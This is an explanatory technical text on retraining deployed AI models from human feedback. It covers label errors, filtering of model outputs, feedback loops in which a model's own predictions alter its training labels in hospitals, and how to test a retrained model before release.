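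The network needed more data to find the correct label when more of the labels were random. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 correctly labelled images when each came with 10 random labels, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase. The squared rule predicts an increase of about 21-fold, because the correct label's lead shrank from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51.

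Rolnick and colleagues also made one wrong digit more common as a label than the other wrong digits. Accuracy barely changed until that digit was almost as common as the correct one. In the refund example, the model is trained only on the wrong label, so the correct label can't outnumber it.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain neural networks, given unlimited data, can reach the best possible accuracy despite random label errors spread evenly over all the wrong answers. With K possible answers, this holds if the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for a yes/no task and almost 99% for a task with 77 answers.

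At practical data sizes, errors do more harm when they are more common in some kinds of case than when they are spread evenly. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) added wrong labels to image, text, table and time-series datasets, at rates of up to 40%. Averaged over 16 datasets, the trained models' F1 score was 75.4 without added errors, 69.7 with evenly spread errors, and 66.5 with errors that were more common in some kinds of case. The pattern varied between datasets, and these models were trained on far less data than the theory assumes.

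A language model can also memorise random errors instead of averaging them out. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, had a small language model sort bank customers' messages by topic, then retrained it on 5,000 records of whether its choices had been right. Accuracy was about 93% with correct feedback. Flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the records lowered it by 0.6, 2.2 and 4.1 percentage points respectively.

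These losses were small because Yuan stopped training early, choosing the version that best predicted a held-out tenth of the feedback. When Yuan trained to the end with 30% of the feedback flipped, accuracy fell to 73.4%, below the 85.1% the model had scored before any retraining. The held-out feedback also contained flips, so early stopping does not need perfect labels, although Yuan tested each error rate only once.

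### Should reviewers relabel old cases or label new ones?

An organisation that can collect more verdicts can use them for second opinions or for new cases. If reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time, at random, a majority vote of three cuts the label error to 10.4%, as in the earlier example. Retraining then needs 1.6 times as many cases as it would with perfect labels, down from 2.8 times. But each case takes three verdicts, so the number of verdicts rises from 2.8 to 4.8 times what perfect labels would require.

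If cases cost nothing, the organisation should label new ones rather than collect more verdicts on the same ones. If preparing a case, for example by gathering the records a reviewer needs, costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a verdict, it is cheaper to get three verdicts per case than one verdict each on more cases. A deployed AI's log supplies cases almost for free, so labelling new cases is better unless reviewers are very unreliable.

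*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested this choice on 12 yes/no datasets by flipping known labels at random and training decision trees. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, labelling new cases was better when 20% of labels were wrong and training began with 50 cases. When 40% were wrong and training began with 100 cases, relabelling was better, even though new cases were free. The formula predicts that new cases would be better both times. It may have been wrong the second time because decision trees average out errors less efficiently than the formula implies.

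When 40% of labels were wrong and a case cost three times as much as a label, collecting five labels per case beat collecting one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. Choosing which cases to relabel also raised average accuracy, from 73.7% when extra labels went to all cases in turn to 79.5% when they went to cases where both the existing labels and the model's predictions were uncertain.

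Sheng and colleagues assumed that labellers make errors independently, but they expected that this would not hold for real labellers. For example, if one reviewer learned the rule on refunds for opened software from an old manual, a second opinion helps only if it comes from someone who did not learn the rule from that manual.

### Correcting for a known error rate

An organisation that knows how often its reviewers err can adjust the training to compensate. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the label a low probability. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace it with a corrected loss. If reviewers flip both answers at the same rate h, it is:

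corrected loss = [(1 − h) × loss for the given label − h × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2h)

Suppose a decision was right, the model gives "right" a probability of 90%, and h is 20%. The ordinary loss is 0.11 if the label says "right" and 2.30 if it says "wrong". The corrected losses are −0.63 and 3.03. Reviewers label the decision "right" 80% of the time and "wrong" 20%, so the corrected loss averages 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with perfect labels.

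Correction matters more when the two error rates differ. The reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 60% of wrong decisions and overturns 5% of correct ones, will call a decision wrong only 32.5% of the time when it has a 50% chance of being wrong. A model trained on these verdicts, and set to flag decisions with a predicted chance of error above 50%, would flag a decision only if the true chance was above 82%. Lowering the threshold to 32.5% would make the model less lenient, but training it on more verdicts would not.

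The correction cannot restore information lost to label errors. On a heart-disease dataset of 270 patients, the corrected method was 83.0% accurate when 20% of labels were wrong, but only 57.0% accurate when 40% were wrong. Always guessing the more common answer would have been about 56% accurate. Under the squared rule, a 40% error rate requires 25 times as much data, and this dataset was already small.

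Yuan used the same idea to correct a model's confidence after training. When 20% of the feedback was wrong, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 16.4 percentage points. Replacing each confidence p with (p − h)/(1 − 2h), where h is the fraction of feedback that is wrong, reduced the gap to 5.1 points.

Both corrections need the error rates. Natarajan and colleagues show that rough values are often good enough, and an organisation can estimate them by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' work. Both also assume that errors depend only on the true answer, which is a more serious limit. The team with the old manual mislabels every refund for opened software and nothing else. The correction would treat the team's 2% of errors as if they were spread across many kinds of request, and the model would still learn to grant those refunds.

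### Finding wrong labels automatically

Software can search for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. One method, SimiFeat, compares each label with those of the most similar cases. Another, confident learning, trains a model on other cases and flags labels that the model gives a low probability. Some tools delete the flagged cases, while others send them to an expert for relabeling.

Goswami and colleagues planted errors in the labels, tested four detectors, and deleted whatever the detectors flagged. SimiFeat was the best at finding the planted errors, with an average score of 78 out of 100 when the errors were evenly spread and 72 when they depended on the case.

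Cleaning the labels with error detectors did little to improve the retrained models. When errors were spread evenly, the models' average F1 score was 69.6 after cleaning with SimiFeat and 69.7 without cleaning. When errors depended on the case, SimiFeat raised the average from 66.5 to 67.2. Confident learning, another detector, lowered the average from 75.4 to 58.8 even when no errors had been added, presumably because it deleted too many correct labels. Goswami and colleagues tuned the detectors only lightly, so a team that adapts one to its own data may get better results.

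Systematic errors are the hardest to detect this way because the wrong labels are consistent. If reviewers mistakenly label nearly every refund for opened software "right", each wrong label will match the labels of similar cases and the predictions of a model trained on them. The detector would instead flag the correct label from the one reviewer who knew the policy. Sending flagged cases to an expert who can check the policy is therefore safer than deleting them.

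### What approvals, rejections and corrections teach

An accurate verdict can still give the model little information. If an AI sorts messages into 77 categories, a verdict of "wrong" rules out one category and leaves 76, while a correction identifies the right one.

Information theory measures how much a message tells someone by how unexpected it was, as −log₂ of its probability, in bits. If the AI gives its chosen category a probability of 80% and divides the rest equally among the other 76, then:

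- an approval provides 0.3 bits, because the AI already expected to be right
- a rejection provides 2.3 bits
- a correction provides 8.6 bits

In a yes/no task, a rejection is as informative as a correction because only one other answer remains. The figures also assume the feedback is correct. A reviewer can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing which of the 76 others is right, so requiring a correction every time may produce more label errors.

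Many teams train only on approved answers and discard the rejected ones. Yuan tested the effect of discarding them by comparing models that each learned from 5,000 logged decisions. One used only the approvals. Another also used the rejections, by minimising (r − p)², where p is the probability the model gives its logged choice and r is 1 if that choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. A rejection lowers the probability of the rejected answer but doesn't identify the correct one. A third model learned from the correct answer to every case.

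| Feedback used in retraining | Accuracy on bank messages | Accuracy on emotions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Approvals only | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| Approvals and rejections | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| Correct answer for every case | 94.6% | 87.1% |

Using the rejections helped most in the second task, recognising which of six emotions a message expressed. More than half of the original model's logged choices in that task were wrong, so discarding the rejections meant discarding most of the feedback. But with only 500 bank messages, using the rejections did not clearly improve accuracy.

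The approvals-only model was also overconfident. On bank messages, 92% of its answers had a confidence of at least 95%, and about 6% of those were wrong. For the model that also learned from rejections, 74% of answers had a confidence that high, and 1.4% of those were wrong.

In training on bank messages, accurate labels did not make up for a poor choice of cases. The model trained only on approvals had 3,342 examples, all correctly labelled according to the dataset. A model given the correct answers to just 1,800 cases, chosen regardless of whether the AI had got them right, did better (92.4%). Approvals come mostly from cases the AI can already handle.

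Yuan simulated the feedback from existing labels, so no reviewer misunderstood a message or ignored an error. The bank dataset has 77 categories, but the model chose from only 10 options for each message, which made a rejection more informative than it would be with all 77. One of the options, "other", was never correct, and the model could learn to avoid it from rejections alone. Some of the figures come from a single training run.

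### Training on outputs that people have filtered

Training on approvals is one form of a wider practice in which a model generates many outputs, people or software remove the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. This filtering matters because repeated training on unfiltered outputs can make a model steadily worse, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the filter must be in a simple yes/no task. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, φ the share of correct answers that the filter keeps, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. With unlimited data, training succeeds if:

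(1 − e)φ > eψ

The correct answers that pass the filter must outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose a model is wrong 60% of the time and the filter keeps 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 36 correct and 30 wrong ones pass, which is enough in theory. If the model is wrong 70% of the time, 27 correct and 35 wrong answers pass, and the new model learns the wrong answers.

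For a human reviewer, φ is 1 − f and ψ is 1 − c. An AI that is right 92% of the time meets the condition with almost any reviewer, but it may not meet it for particular types of case. If the AI gets 80% of refunds for opened software wrong, a reviewer who approves 95% of its correct decisions and 40% of its wrong ones will approve 19 correct and 32 wrong decisions out of every 100. The organisation therefore needs to apply the condition to each important type of case separately.

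Feng and colleagues tested filtering on a small model that computed eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model often produced a good answer but could not reliably select it from among its other answers. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct value 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time, but the candidate it ranked most likely was that accurate only 19% of the time.

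A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers performed worse than the original. With a perfect filter, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the original. The new model could still match the original if the filter kept every good answer and slightly more than half of the bad ones, but not if the filter was much weaker. Filters can therefore be useful even when they make many errors.

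A model that does a task well may still be poor at selecting training examples for it. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries and trained it on a selection of them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection from Llama-2's summaries was about as good as a random one. Llama-2's own selection worked better. The best filter compared each summary with one written by a professional, and training on the top eighth worked better than training on all the professionals' summaries. That filter needs a human answer for every case, which few review teams have.

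Repeated filtering also gradually moves the model towards the answers the filter favours, even if those answers are wrong. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved this for a simple statistical model. Suppose the true value is 10, the filter favours answers near 11, and the model starts at 9.5. If each round of training halves the model's distance from 11, it moves to 10.25, then 10.63, then 10.81. The first round halves the model's error, but after the second the error is larger than at the start. A stricter filter would only move the model to 11 sooner.

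In practice, several rounds of retraining can still be worthwhile. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its own images that a second model judged most realistic. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of one trained on 60,000 real images. The second model had also learned from 60,000 real images, so it supplied knowledge the generator lacked. When the second model was weaker, image quality stopped improving early or got worse.

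Filtering by people's preferences can also go wrong when someone manipulates the choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that a model retrained on manipulated choices can come to match what users want only under specific conditions, and presents attacks designed to prevent that match.

Honest filtering can also backfire when several models learn from one another. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's. When a model learns only from itself, more human selection brings it closer to its users' preferences. With two models, more selection for one also changes the other, and the first then trains on the other's changed outputs. They found that this can weaken the benefit or even leave the first model further from its users'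 preferences than before.

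## When the AI's decisions change the labels it later learns from

Wrong labels can come from an AI's own decisions as well as from reviewers' mistakes. People act on those decisions, and their actions can change the outcomes that later become the AI's training data.

A model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die might raise a false alarm about a patient who would have survived with treatment. If the doctors believe the alarm and switch to palliative care, which relieves suffering but does not try to cure, and the patient dies, the record will show a correct prediction. If the model then raises a correct alarm about another patient, and the doctors save that patient with extra treatment, the record will show a wrong prediction.

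A retrained model learns to raise more alarms when earlier false alarms brought about the outcome they predicted, and to underestimate risk when earlier correct alarms prevented harm. In both cases the record describes events accurately, so a reviewer who checks it against the patient's file will find nothing wrong. The label is an error only because the model is meant to predict what would have happened without its alarm.

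### False alarms that come true

Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients will die whatever the doctors do. The model wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,000, and all 900 errors enter the record as deaths. Then 900 of the 1,900 recorded deaths (47%) are false labels. If later review corrects half of them, 450 of the remaining 1,450 recorded deaths (31%) are still false. To bring the share below 10%, reviewers would have to correct about 88% of the errors.

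A much lower error rate can do the same damage when the outcome is rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients would die anyway, a model that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would add 99 false deaths to the 100 real ones.

The hospital could not see the problem in its own figures. Suppose the model in the first example also flagged 800 of the 1,000 patients who were going to die.

| | Compared with the truth | Compared with the record |
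|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | 47% | 100% |
| All predictions that were right | 89% | 98% |

When the hospital retrains the model, the model learns to predict death for patients like the 900. It may then wrongly flag others who resemble them, and those errors enter the next set of labels, a process called error amplification.

The problem also occurs outside hospitals. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis of how the property website Zillow's price estimates amplified errors in house prices. They also cite a proof that if a city sends police only where officers have discovered crime, all the police will eventually go to the area that started with a slightly higher crime rate.

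### Two decades of simulated updates

Adam and colleagues simulated error amplification with records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained models to predict death within 48 hours using data from 1996 to 1998, then updated the models every year until 2019, testing each version on the following year's patients. Whenever a model predicted death for a patient who survived, they changed that patient's label to "died" before the next update.

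The researchers assumed that every patient the AI wrongly flagged went on to have the predicted outcome, as if the AI made all the decisions alone. This is a worst case, since real doctors would ignore some alarms and some patients would survive a wrong decision. Because the researchers still had the original outcomes, they could see the models' true performance fall. A hospital with only the altered records could have seen stable or even improving results.

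*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of the same hospital, compared updated models with one that was never updated. Yearly updates gave much better results when the labels were clean, but the model that was never updated did better when the model's false alarms had altered the labels.

The 2020 study also found that AUROC can miss the damage even when the test labels are correct. In one simulation, it stayed stable over 50 updates while the model flagged a growing share of survivors. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, which barely changed. The cut-off for flagging patients did change. The researchers reset it after each update to keep false alarms at 20%, but the data they used included altered records, in which many false alarms counted as correct.

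A trial before release would not reveal the problem either if the hospital hid the predictions from its doctors, as many hospitals do in early trials, because the doctors could not act on predictions they had not seen.

### Model size, cut-offs and old data

When the initial false-alarm rate was 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple method with far fewer parameters. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. With clean labels, the large network eventually performed better, so choosing a small model for safety means giving up some performance.

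Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every detail of its training data, can also limit the damage. Adam and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Both greatly slowed the large network's decline. All the networks already used early stopping, which had limited the harm from random errors in Yuan's experiment, but it was not enough here.

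The cut-off also mattered. The one with the best initial F1 score flagged 19% of survivors. A stricter one flagged 9% and started with a lower F1 score, but led to better models on average after 2002. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend simulating several updates before choosing a cut-off or a model, and judging each option by its average performance over time.

Keeping old data dilutes the false labels, but less so as new records accumulate. If the hospital in the example above had 10,000 clean records from before the model's release, 31% of all recorded deaths would be false after the first year, compared with 47% in the new records alone. After five such years the share would be 43%, even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

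In the 2022 simulations, frequent small updates did no more harm than occasional large ones when the researchers kept all the data, but significantly more when they discarded older records. This conflicts with the usual advice on drift. Earlier research on the same hospital had found it best to retrain on only the past year's data, because the model then adapted quickly after the hospital replaced its record system in 2008. In the 2020 simulations, retraining this way was among the worst policies once false alarms could alter the labels.

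### Why software struggles to find the false labels

Adam and colleagues tested three automatic ways of finding altered labels:

- picking out the flagged cases in which the model had the least confidence
- retraining without one case at a time, to see whether the model improved
- Data Shapley, which estimates each case's value by adding it to many different subsets of the data

The experiments used two public datasets, one on personal income and one on credit risk. All three methods found randomly flipped income labels more often than chance would. Labels altered by the model's own errors were harder to find, and on the credit data none of the methods beat chance.

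As with reviewers' systematic errors, the likely reason is that the false labels agree with the model's predictions, so they do not stand out.

Methods that adjusted the training as a whole did better than those that looked for individual errors. One gave less weight to cases that pulled the model away from a small set of clean labels. Another corrected the model's probabilities for its known false-alarm rate. Both slowed the decline on the hospital data, but both need trustworthy labels, the first to guide the weights and the second to measure the false-alarm rate.

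### What review can correct

Human correction can work better than a stricter cut-off. Adam and colleagues compared two models that each caused about 10% of survivors to be recorded as deaths at the first update. One wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors, but random corrections kept half of those errors out of the record. The other used a stricter cut-off and wrongly predicted death for only 10%, and none of its errors were corrected. The model with random corrections deteriorated considerably less.

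The difference comes from which errors remain. A stricter cut-off removes the borderline false alarms and leaves the ones the model is most confident about. Every patient of that kind then gets the same wrong label, so the error is systematic. Random correction leaves some correct labels among every kind of patient, and the model can learn from them.

Real reviewers would not correct errors at random, as the simulation does. They might miss the same high-confidence mistakes every time, which would make their corrections less useful than in the simulation.

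They may also be unable to tell what the right label was. If a model recommends a diagnostic test, a clinician can judge later whether the patient needed it. If it recommends palliative care and the patient dies, nobody can observe what treatment would have done. The clinician's opinion afterwards is unreliable, because seeing the prediction may have changed it.

Adam and colleagues therefore suggest that clinicians record their opinion before they see the prediction and again immediately afterwards. If a doctor first expects a patient to survive but then agrees with the alarm, the change shows how much the model influenced the decision. To avoid disrupting the ward, the hospital would do this only for a random subset of patients. It could then measure how often clinicians and the model agree, and leave cases with unreliable predictions out of retraining.

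They did not test this proposal. A doctor's first opinion can also be wrong, so it cannot replace the true outcome. But it is free of the model's influence in that case, while any opinion collected afterwards may not be.

### When accuracy and bias grow together

An AI can also alter the labels it learns from without changing any outcome. If a support agent leaves the AI's suggested category in place, or a user posts a photo with its automatic tag, the AI's answer may become a label that nobody checked.

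Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, simulated this by adding 5,000 images to the training data in each round, some labelled by people and the rest by the latest model. In one experiment, half of all the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the training set had grown from 50,000 images to 500,000.

| Share of new labels from the model | Change in accuracy | Change in share of images called dogs |
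|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.4% | +0.3% |
| 80% | +1.6% | +0.8% |

More data made the models more accurate overall, even though many labels came from earlier models. But it also made them give the most common answer slightly too often, which an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have missed.

The bias was much larger in a second experiment, in which models described what people in photographs were doing. For activities such as cooking, 70% of the labelled people were women, but the first model already labelled people as women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities that mostly showed men, the model's labels shifted further towards men in the same way.

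Taori and Hashimoto explain the mechanism with photographs of healthcare workers who could be either nurses or doctors. If two-thirds are nurses and the images give no further clue, a model that always picks the more likely answer will label all of them nurses. The next model then learns from data with too many nurses. A model that applied the label "nurse" two-thirds of the time would make more mistakes on individual photographs, but it would keep the proportions right.

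Fresh human labels limit the growth. If each round adds m labels from people and k from the model, and a newly trained model exaggerates a bias in its training data by at most δ, then under certain conditions the total exaggeration never exceeds:

δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 2δ when people supply half of the new labels and 5δ when they supply a fifth. The limit gives useful protection when δ is small, as it was for the dogs. In the photographs of people, δ was about 20 percentage points, so even 2δ would allow the share of women to rise from 70% to 100%. The formula also assumes that people label a fair sample of cases and are not influenced by the model, but operators who merely approve the model's suggestions are influenced by it.

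### Correct alarms that prevent the outcome

A successful warning causes the opposite problem. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with deliberately exaggerated figures. A group of pregnant women have a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A risk score identifies them, doctors prescribe aspirin, and the risk falls to 2%. If the hospital retrains the score on these outcomes, the new score will rate such women as low risk. Doctors then stop giving them special attention, and the real risk rises to perhaps 70%, which is worse than with no score.

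*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that if an organisation keeps retraining in this way, the predictions may swing between two values forever or settle at a point where the model predicts its own effect.

Suppose patients have a 50% risk of a heart attack without treatment and 10% with it. In one hospital, doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. In another, doctors treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk, so they treat half when the prediction is 50%. Each new version of the model learns from the heart attack rate that the hospital recorded while using the previous version.

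| Version | Prediction, all treated above 20% | Prediction, treatment in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 36% |

In the first hospital, every other version of the model leaves all these patients untreated. In the second, the prediction settles at about 36%. It then matches the recorded outcomes almost perfectly, but it understates the risk patients would face without treatment, and doctors treat fewer patients than they did with the original model. Liley and colleagues also showed that better methods of fitting the model can make its actual performance worse. More accurate labels would not help, because the recorded outcomes are already accurate.

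Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect with hospital records. They assumed that only 5% of a model's correct alarms prevented a death. After one retraining, the model's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if no alarms had changed a patient's outcome. At a cut-off that caught 90% of deaths, it wrongly flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%.

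Some of that loss may have other causes. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly considered safe were harmed by neglect. And the researchers scored the models on data that still included earlier altered outcomes, so prevented deaths may have counted as false alarms. In the published version of the study, specificity (the share of survivors left unflagged) fell by between 9% and 39% in relative terms, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

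One model can also change the labels that another learns from. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues used a model that warned of kidney injury, which can lead to death. When half of its correct alarms worked, 185 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the training data for a separate model that predicted mortality. The team retraining the mortality model might never learn why those patients had survived.

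### What CHARTwatch's clinicians reported

Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch to warn that patients on its medical wards may deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain it, researchers tried to measure how much its alerts had changed outcomes. In a 2025 research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. They tended to take more clinical action after alerts they agreed with.

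The researchers then simulated retraining under various conditions. In the simulation that best matched CHARTwatch, the model caught 70% of deteriorations and an alert saved the patient 10% of the time. They estimated that each retraining would lower AUROC by less than 2%, but that these losses would add up.

This result is far milder than that of Vaid and colleagues, who assumed that alarms worked half as often. The two studies used different models, patients and assumptions, so neither figure will transfer directly to another hospital. Even small losses could matter if retraining is frequent. Five retrainings that each lost almost 2% would add up to a loss of nearly 10%, whereas the unchanged model in the Perth study lost about 6% of its AUROC to drift in five years.

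The estimate also depends on a small survey. If 10 of 100 alerts changed the outcome, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The clinicians also gave their views after the alert, which may have influenced them, so some who said they had expected the deterioration may not have. Recording their opinions before the prediction, as the 2022 study recommends, would have made the estimate more reliable.

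### Dropping the affected cases

The simplest remedy is to leave out cases whose labels the AI may have altered. In the 2020 simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping every new case that the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the cases with false labels. Dropping positive cases at random was nearly as good, but dropping low-confidence ones was worse than random. Discarding flagged cases also improved AUROC when no labels had changed, so part of the benefit may be specific to this dataset.

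Colacci and colleagues tried dropping only the patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. But most of these alerts may have been false alarms. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with alerts would deteriorate without treatment, and that treatment prevents it in 3 of them. The hospital would discard 73 cases to remove 3 misleading labels, losing 70 examples of the model's real mistakes. Every remaining patient with an alert would have deteriorated, so a model retrained on the remaining data could become too quick to raise the alarm.

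In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, dropping patients whose care the model had influenced recovered only part of the lost performance. Adding a marker for these patients also recovered only part of it, because the models relied too heavily on the marker and then did worse on new patients.

### Comparison groups without the AI

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of people for whom the hospital does not calculate the score. They receive ordinary care, and the hospital retrains the model on their outcomes alone. People who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group, because the score was part of the reason doctors did not treat them.

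People in the holdout set go without a tool that could help them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, argue that this becomes harder to justify once the AI is part of standard care. But Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives can be less ethical, since an outdated or badly retrained score harms everyone, while a holdout set limits the harm to a few. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, using a holdout set eventually brings the rate of harm close to the lowest achievable.

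The group from whom the AI is withheld must be large enough to train a good model, but no larger. For the pre-eclampsia score, the recommended size is about 10,000 women. A national programme could manage that, but few single hospitals see so many pregnancies in a year. The argument for withholding the AI is also weaker if it saves many lives and drifts slowly, because withholding it then does more harm and updating it brings less benefit.

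A hospital could instead pause the AI for everyone for a short time. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that this allows an unbiased evaluation, but that staff who act on the predictions would need other work in the meantime. Outside medicine, comparison groups can take much less effort. A company could have support agents classify a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's suggestion, which would take a little of their time.

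### Recording what people did

Treatment can prevent a predicted illness and so change the label the AI later learns from, but it cannot change a label that records what a scan already showed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging AI's findings. Clinicians then inspect the disagreements. The labels can still be biased if the radiologist saw the AI's finding before writing the report.

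When a model predicts future events, the organisation needs to know who acted on its predictions. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to track how and when staff follow a model's advice, because patients' records otherwise don't show which outcomes those actions changed.

Ansari and colleagues show how such records can correct a model's measured performance. Suppose a model raises alerts for 200 patients and 60 of them deteriorate, so 30% of its alerts look correct. According to hospital records, the alerts led to 80 extra patients receiving a treatment that lowers the risk of deterioration by 50 percentage points. The alerts therefore prevented about 40 cases. Adding these to the 60 observed cases raises the corrected figure to 100 out of 200, or 50%.

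In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true values, while the uncorrected share of correct alerts was about 65% too low in relative terms. But the method needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. If doctors treat the sickest patients first and the records do not show how sick they were, the treatment will look less effective than it is. The correction also adjusts only the total and does not identify which 40 patients were saved. It can therefore make a test of the model more accurate, but it does not repair the individual labels used to retrain the model.

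## Testing a retrained model before release

A retrained model can be worse than the one it would replace, even if it learned from more data. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) gives chance variation in the data as one reason. Reviewers' systematic errors and outcomes altered by the AI can also produce a poor model. An organisation therefore needs to compare the two models before release, using labels that do not share the faults of the training data.

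### Why the retraining labels cannot judge the result

Suppose 2% of a shop's refund requests are for opened software, and its current model correctly refuses them all. The model's errors on other requests amount to 5% of all requests. Reviewers working from the old manual label every refusal for opened software as a mistake. A model retrained on their labels reduces the other errors to 4% of all requests, but wrongly grants every refund for opened software.

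| | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 6% |
| Error rate according to the reviewers' labels | 7% | 4% |

The retrained model is worse, but it appears to make far fewer errors when tested. Holding back some of the labelled cases for testing would not help, because the same reviewers labelled them.

### An independent test set

A random audit of recent decisions is a good source of test cases because it represents the requests the system now receives. Reviewers should decide each case without seeing the current or retrained model's answer, so that anchoring does not favour either model.

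Hiding the AI's answers from test reviewers does not correct their mistaken beliefs, so the shop also needs reviewers who know the current policy. A later event that reveals the right answer is an even better label, if the AI could not have influenced that event.

The team must also keep cases related to the test cases out of training, because a model that has learned from one of a patient's hospital visits may do unusually well on another. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping all of a patient's visits in the same part of the data. Testing on cases from after the training period gives a fairer idea of how the model will handle future ones.

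### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). If each model gets its own random sample, the number of cases per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] / (e₁ − e₂)²

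Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The test needs about 6,700 cases per model.

If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, the team needs about 15,900 test cases. In a yes/no task, a wrong label reverses whether an answer is scored as correct, so true error rates of 5% and 4% appear as 9.5% and 8.6%. This shrinks the gap between the models from 1 point to 0.9, and the extra apparent errors make the measured rates vary more by chance.

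Testing both models on the same cases usually requires far fewer cases than testing each on a separate set. Suppose the new model corrects the old one's answer in 2% of cases and introduces an error in 1%. The models then disagree on 3% of cases, and only those cases help determine which model is better.

| Design | Cases needed with perfect labels | Cases needed with 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
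| Separate samples, per model | 6,700 | 15,900 |
| Same cases for both models | 2,350 | 2,900 |

Label errors matter less in the shared test because an error on a case where the models agree affects both scores equally. How many fewer cases the shared test needs depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagreed on 7% of cases, with the same one-point improvement, the shared test would need about 5,500 cases even with perfect labels.

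Reviewers need to judge only the cases where the two models disagree, about 70 of the 2,350 in the first example. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) turned this idea into a test that runs both models on live requests and asks people to label a sample of the disagreements. In experiments on recorded data, the test needed a median of 327 labels to produce a result, compared with 2,906 when people labelled cases regardless of whether the models agreed.

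Some updates can pass without any labels. If two models give different answers on only 0.5% of cases, the new model's error rate can be at most half a percentage point higher than the old one's, whatever the right answers are. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. The method also lets a team check the results every day and stop early without the added risk of a false result that this would bring in an ordinary test. But its guarantees cover only tasks with definite answers, not open-ended chatbot replies. Labelling only disagreements also leaves the overall error rate unknown, because both models may be wrong where they agree.

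### Picking the best of several candidates

Teams often train several versions and release the one with the highest test score. That score is probably too high, because picking the highest score favors versions that got lucky on the test cases. If 20 versions are no better than the current model, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

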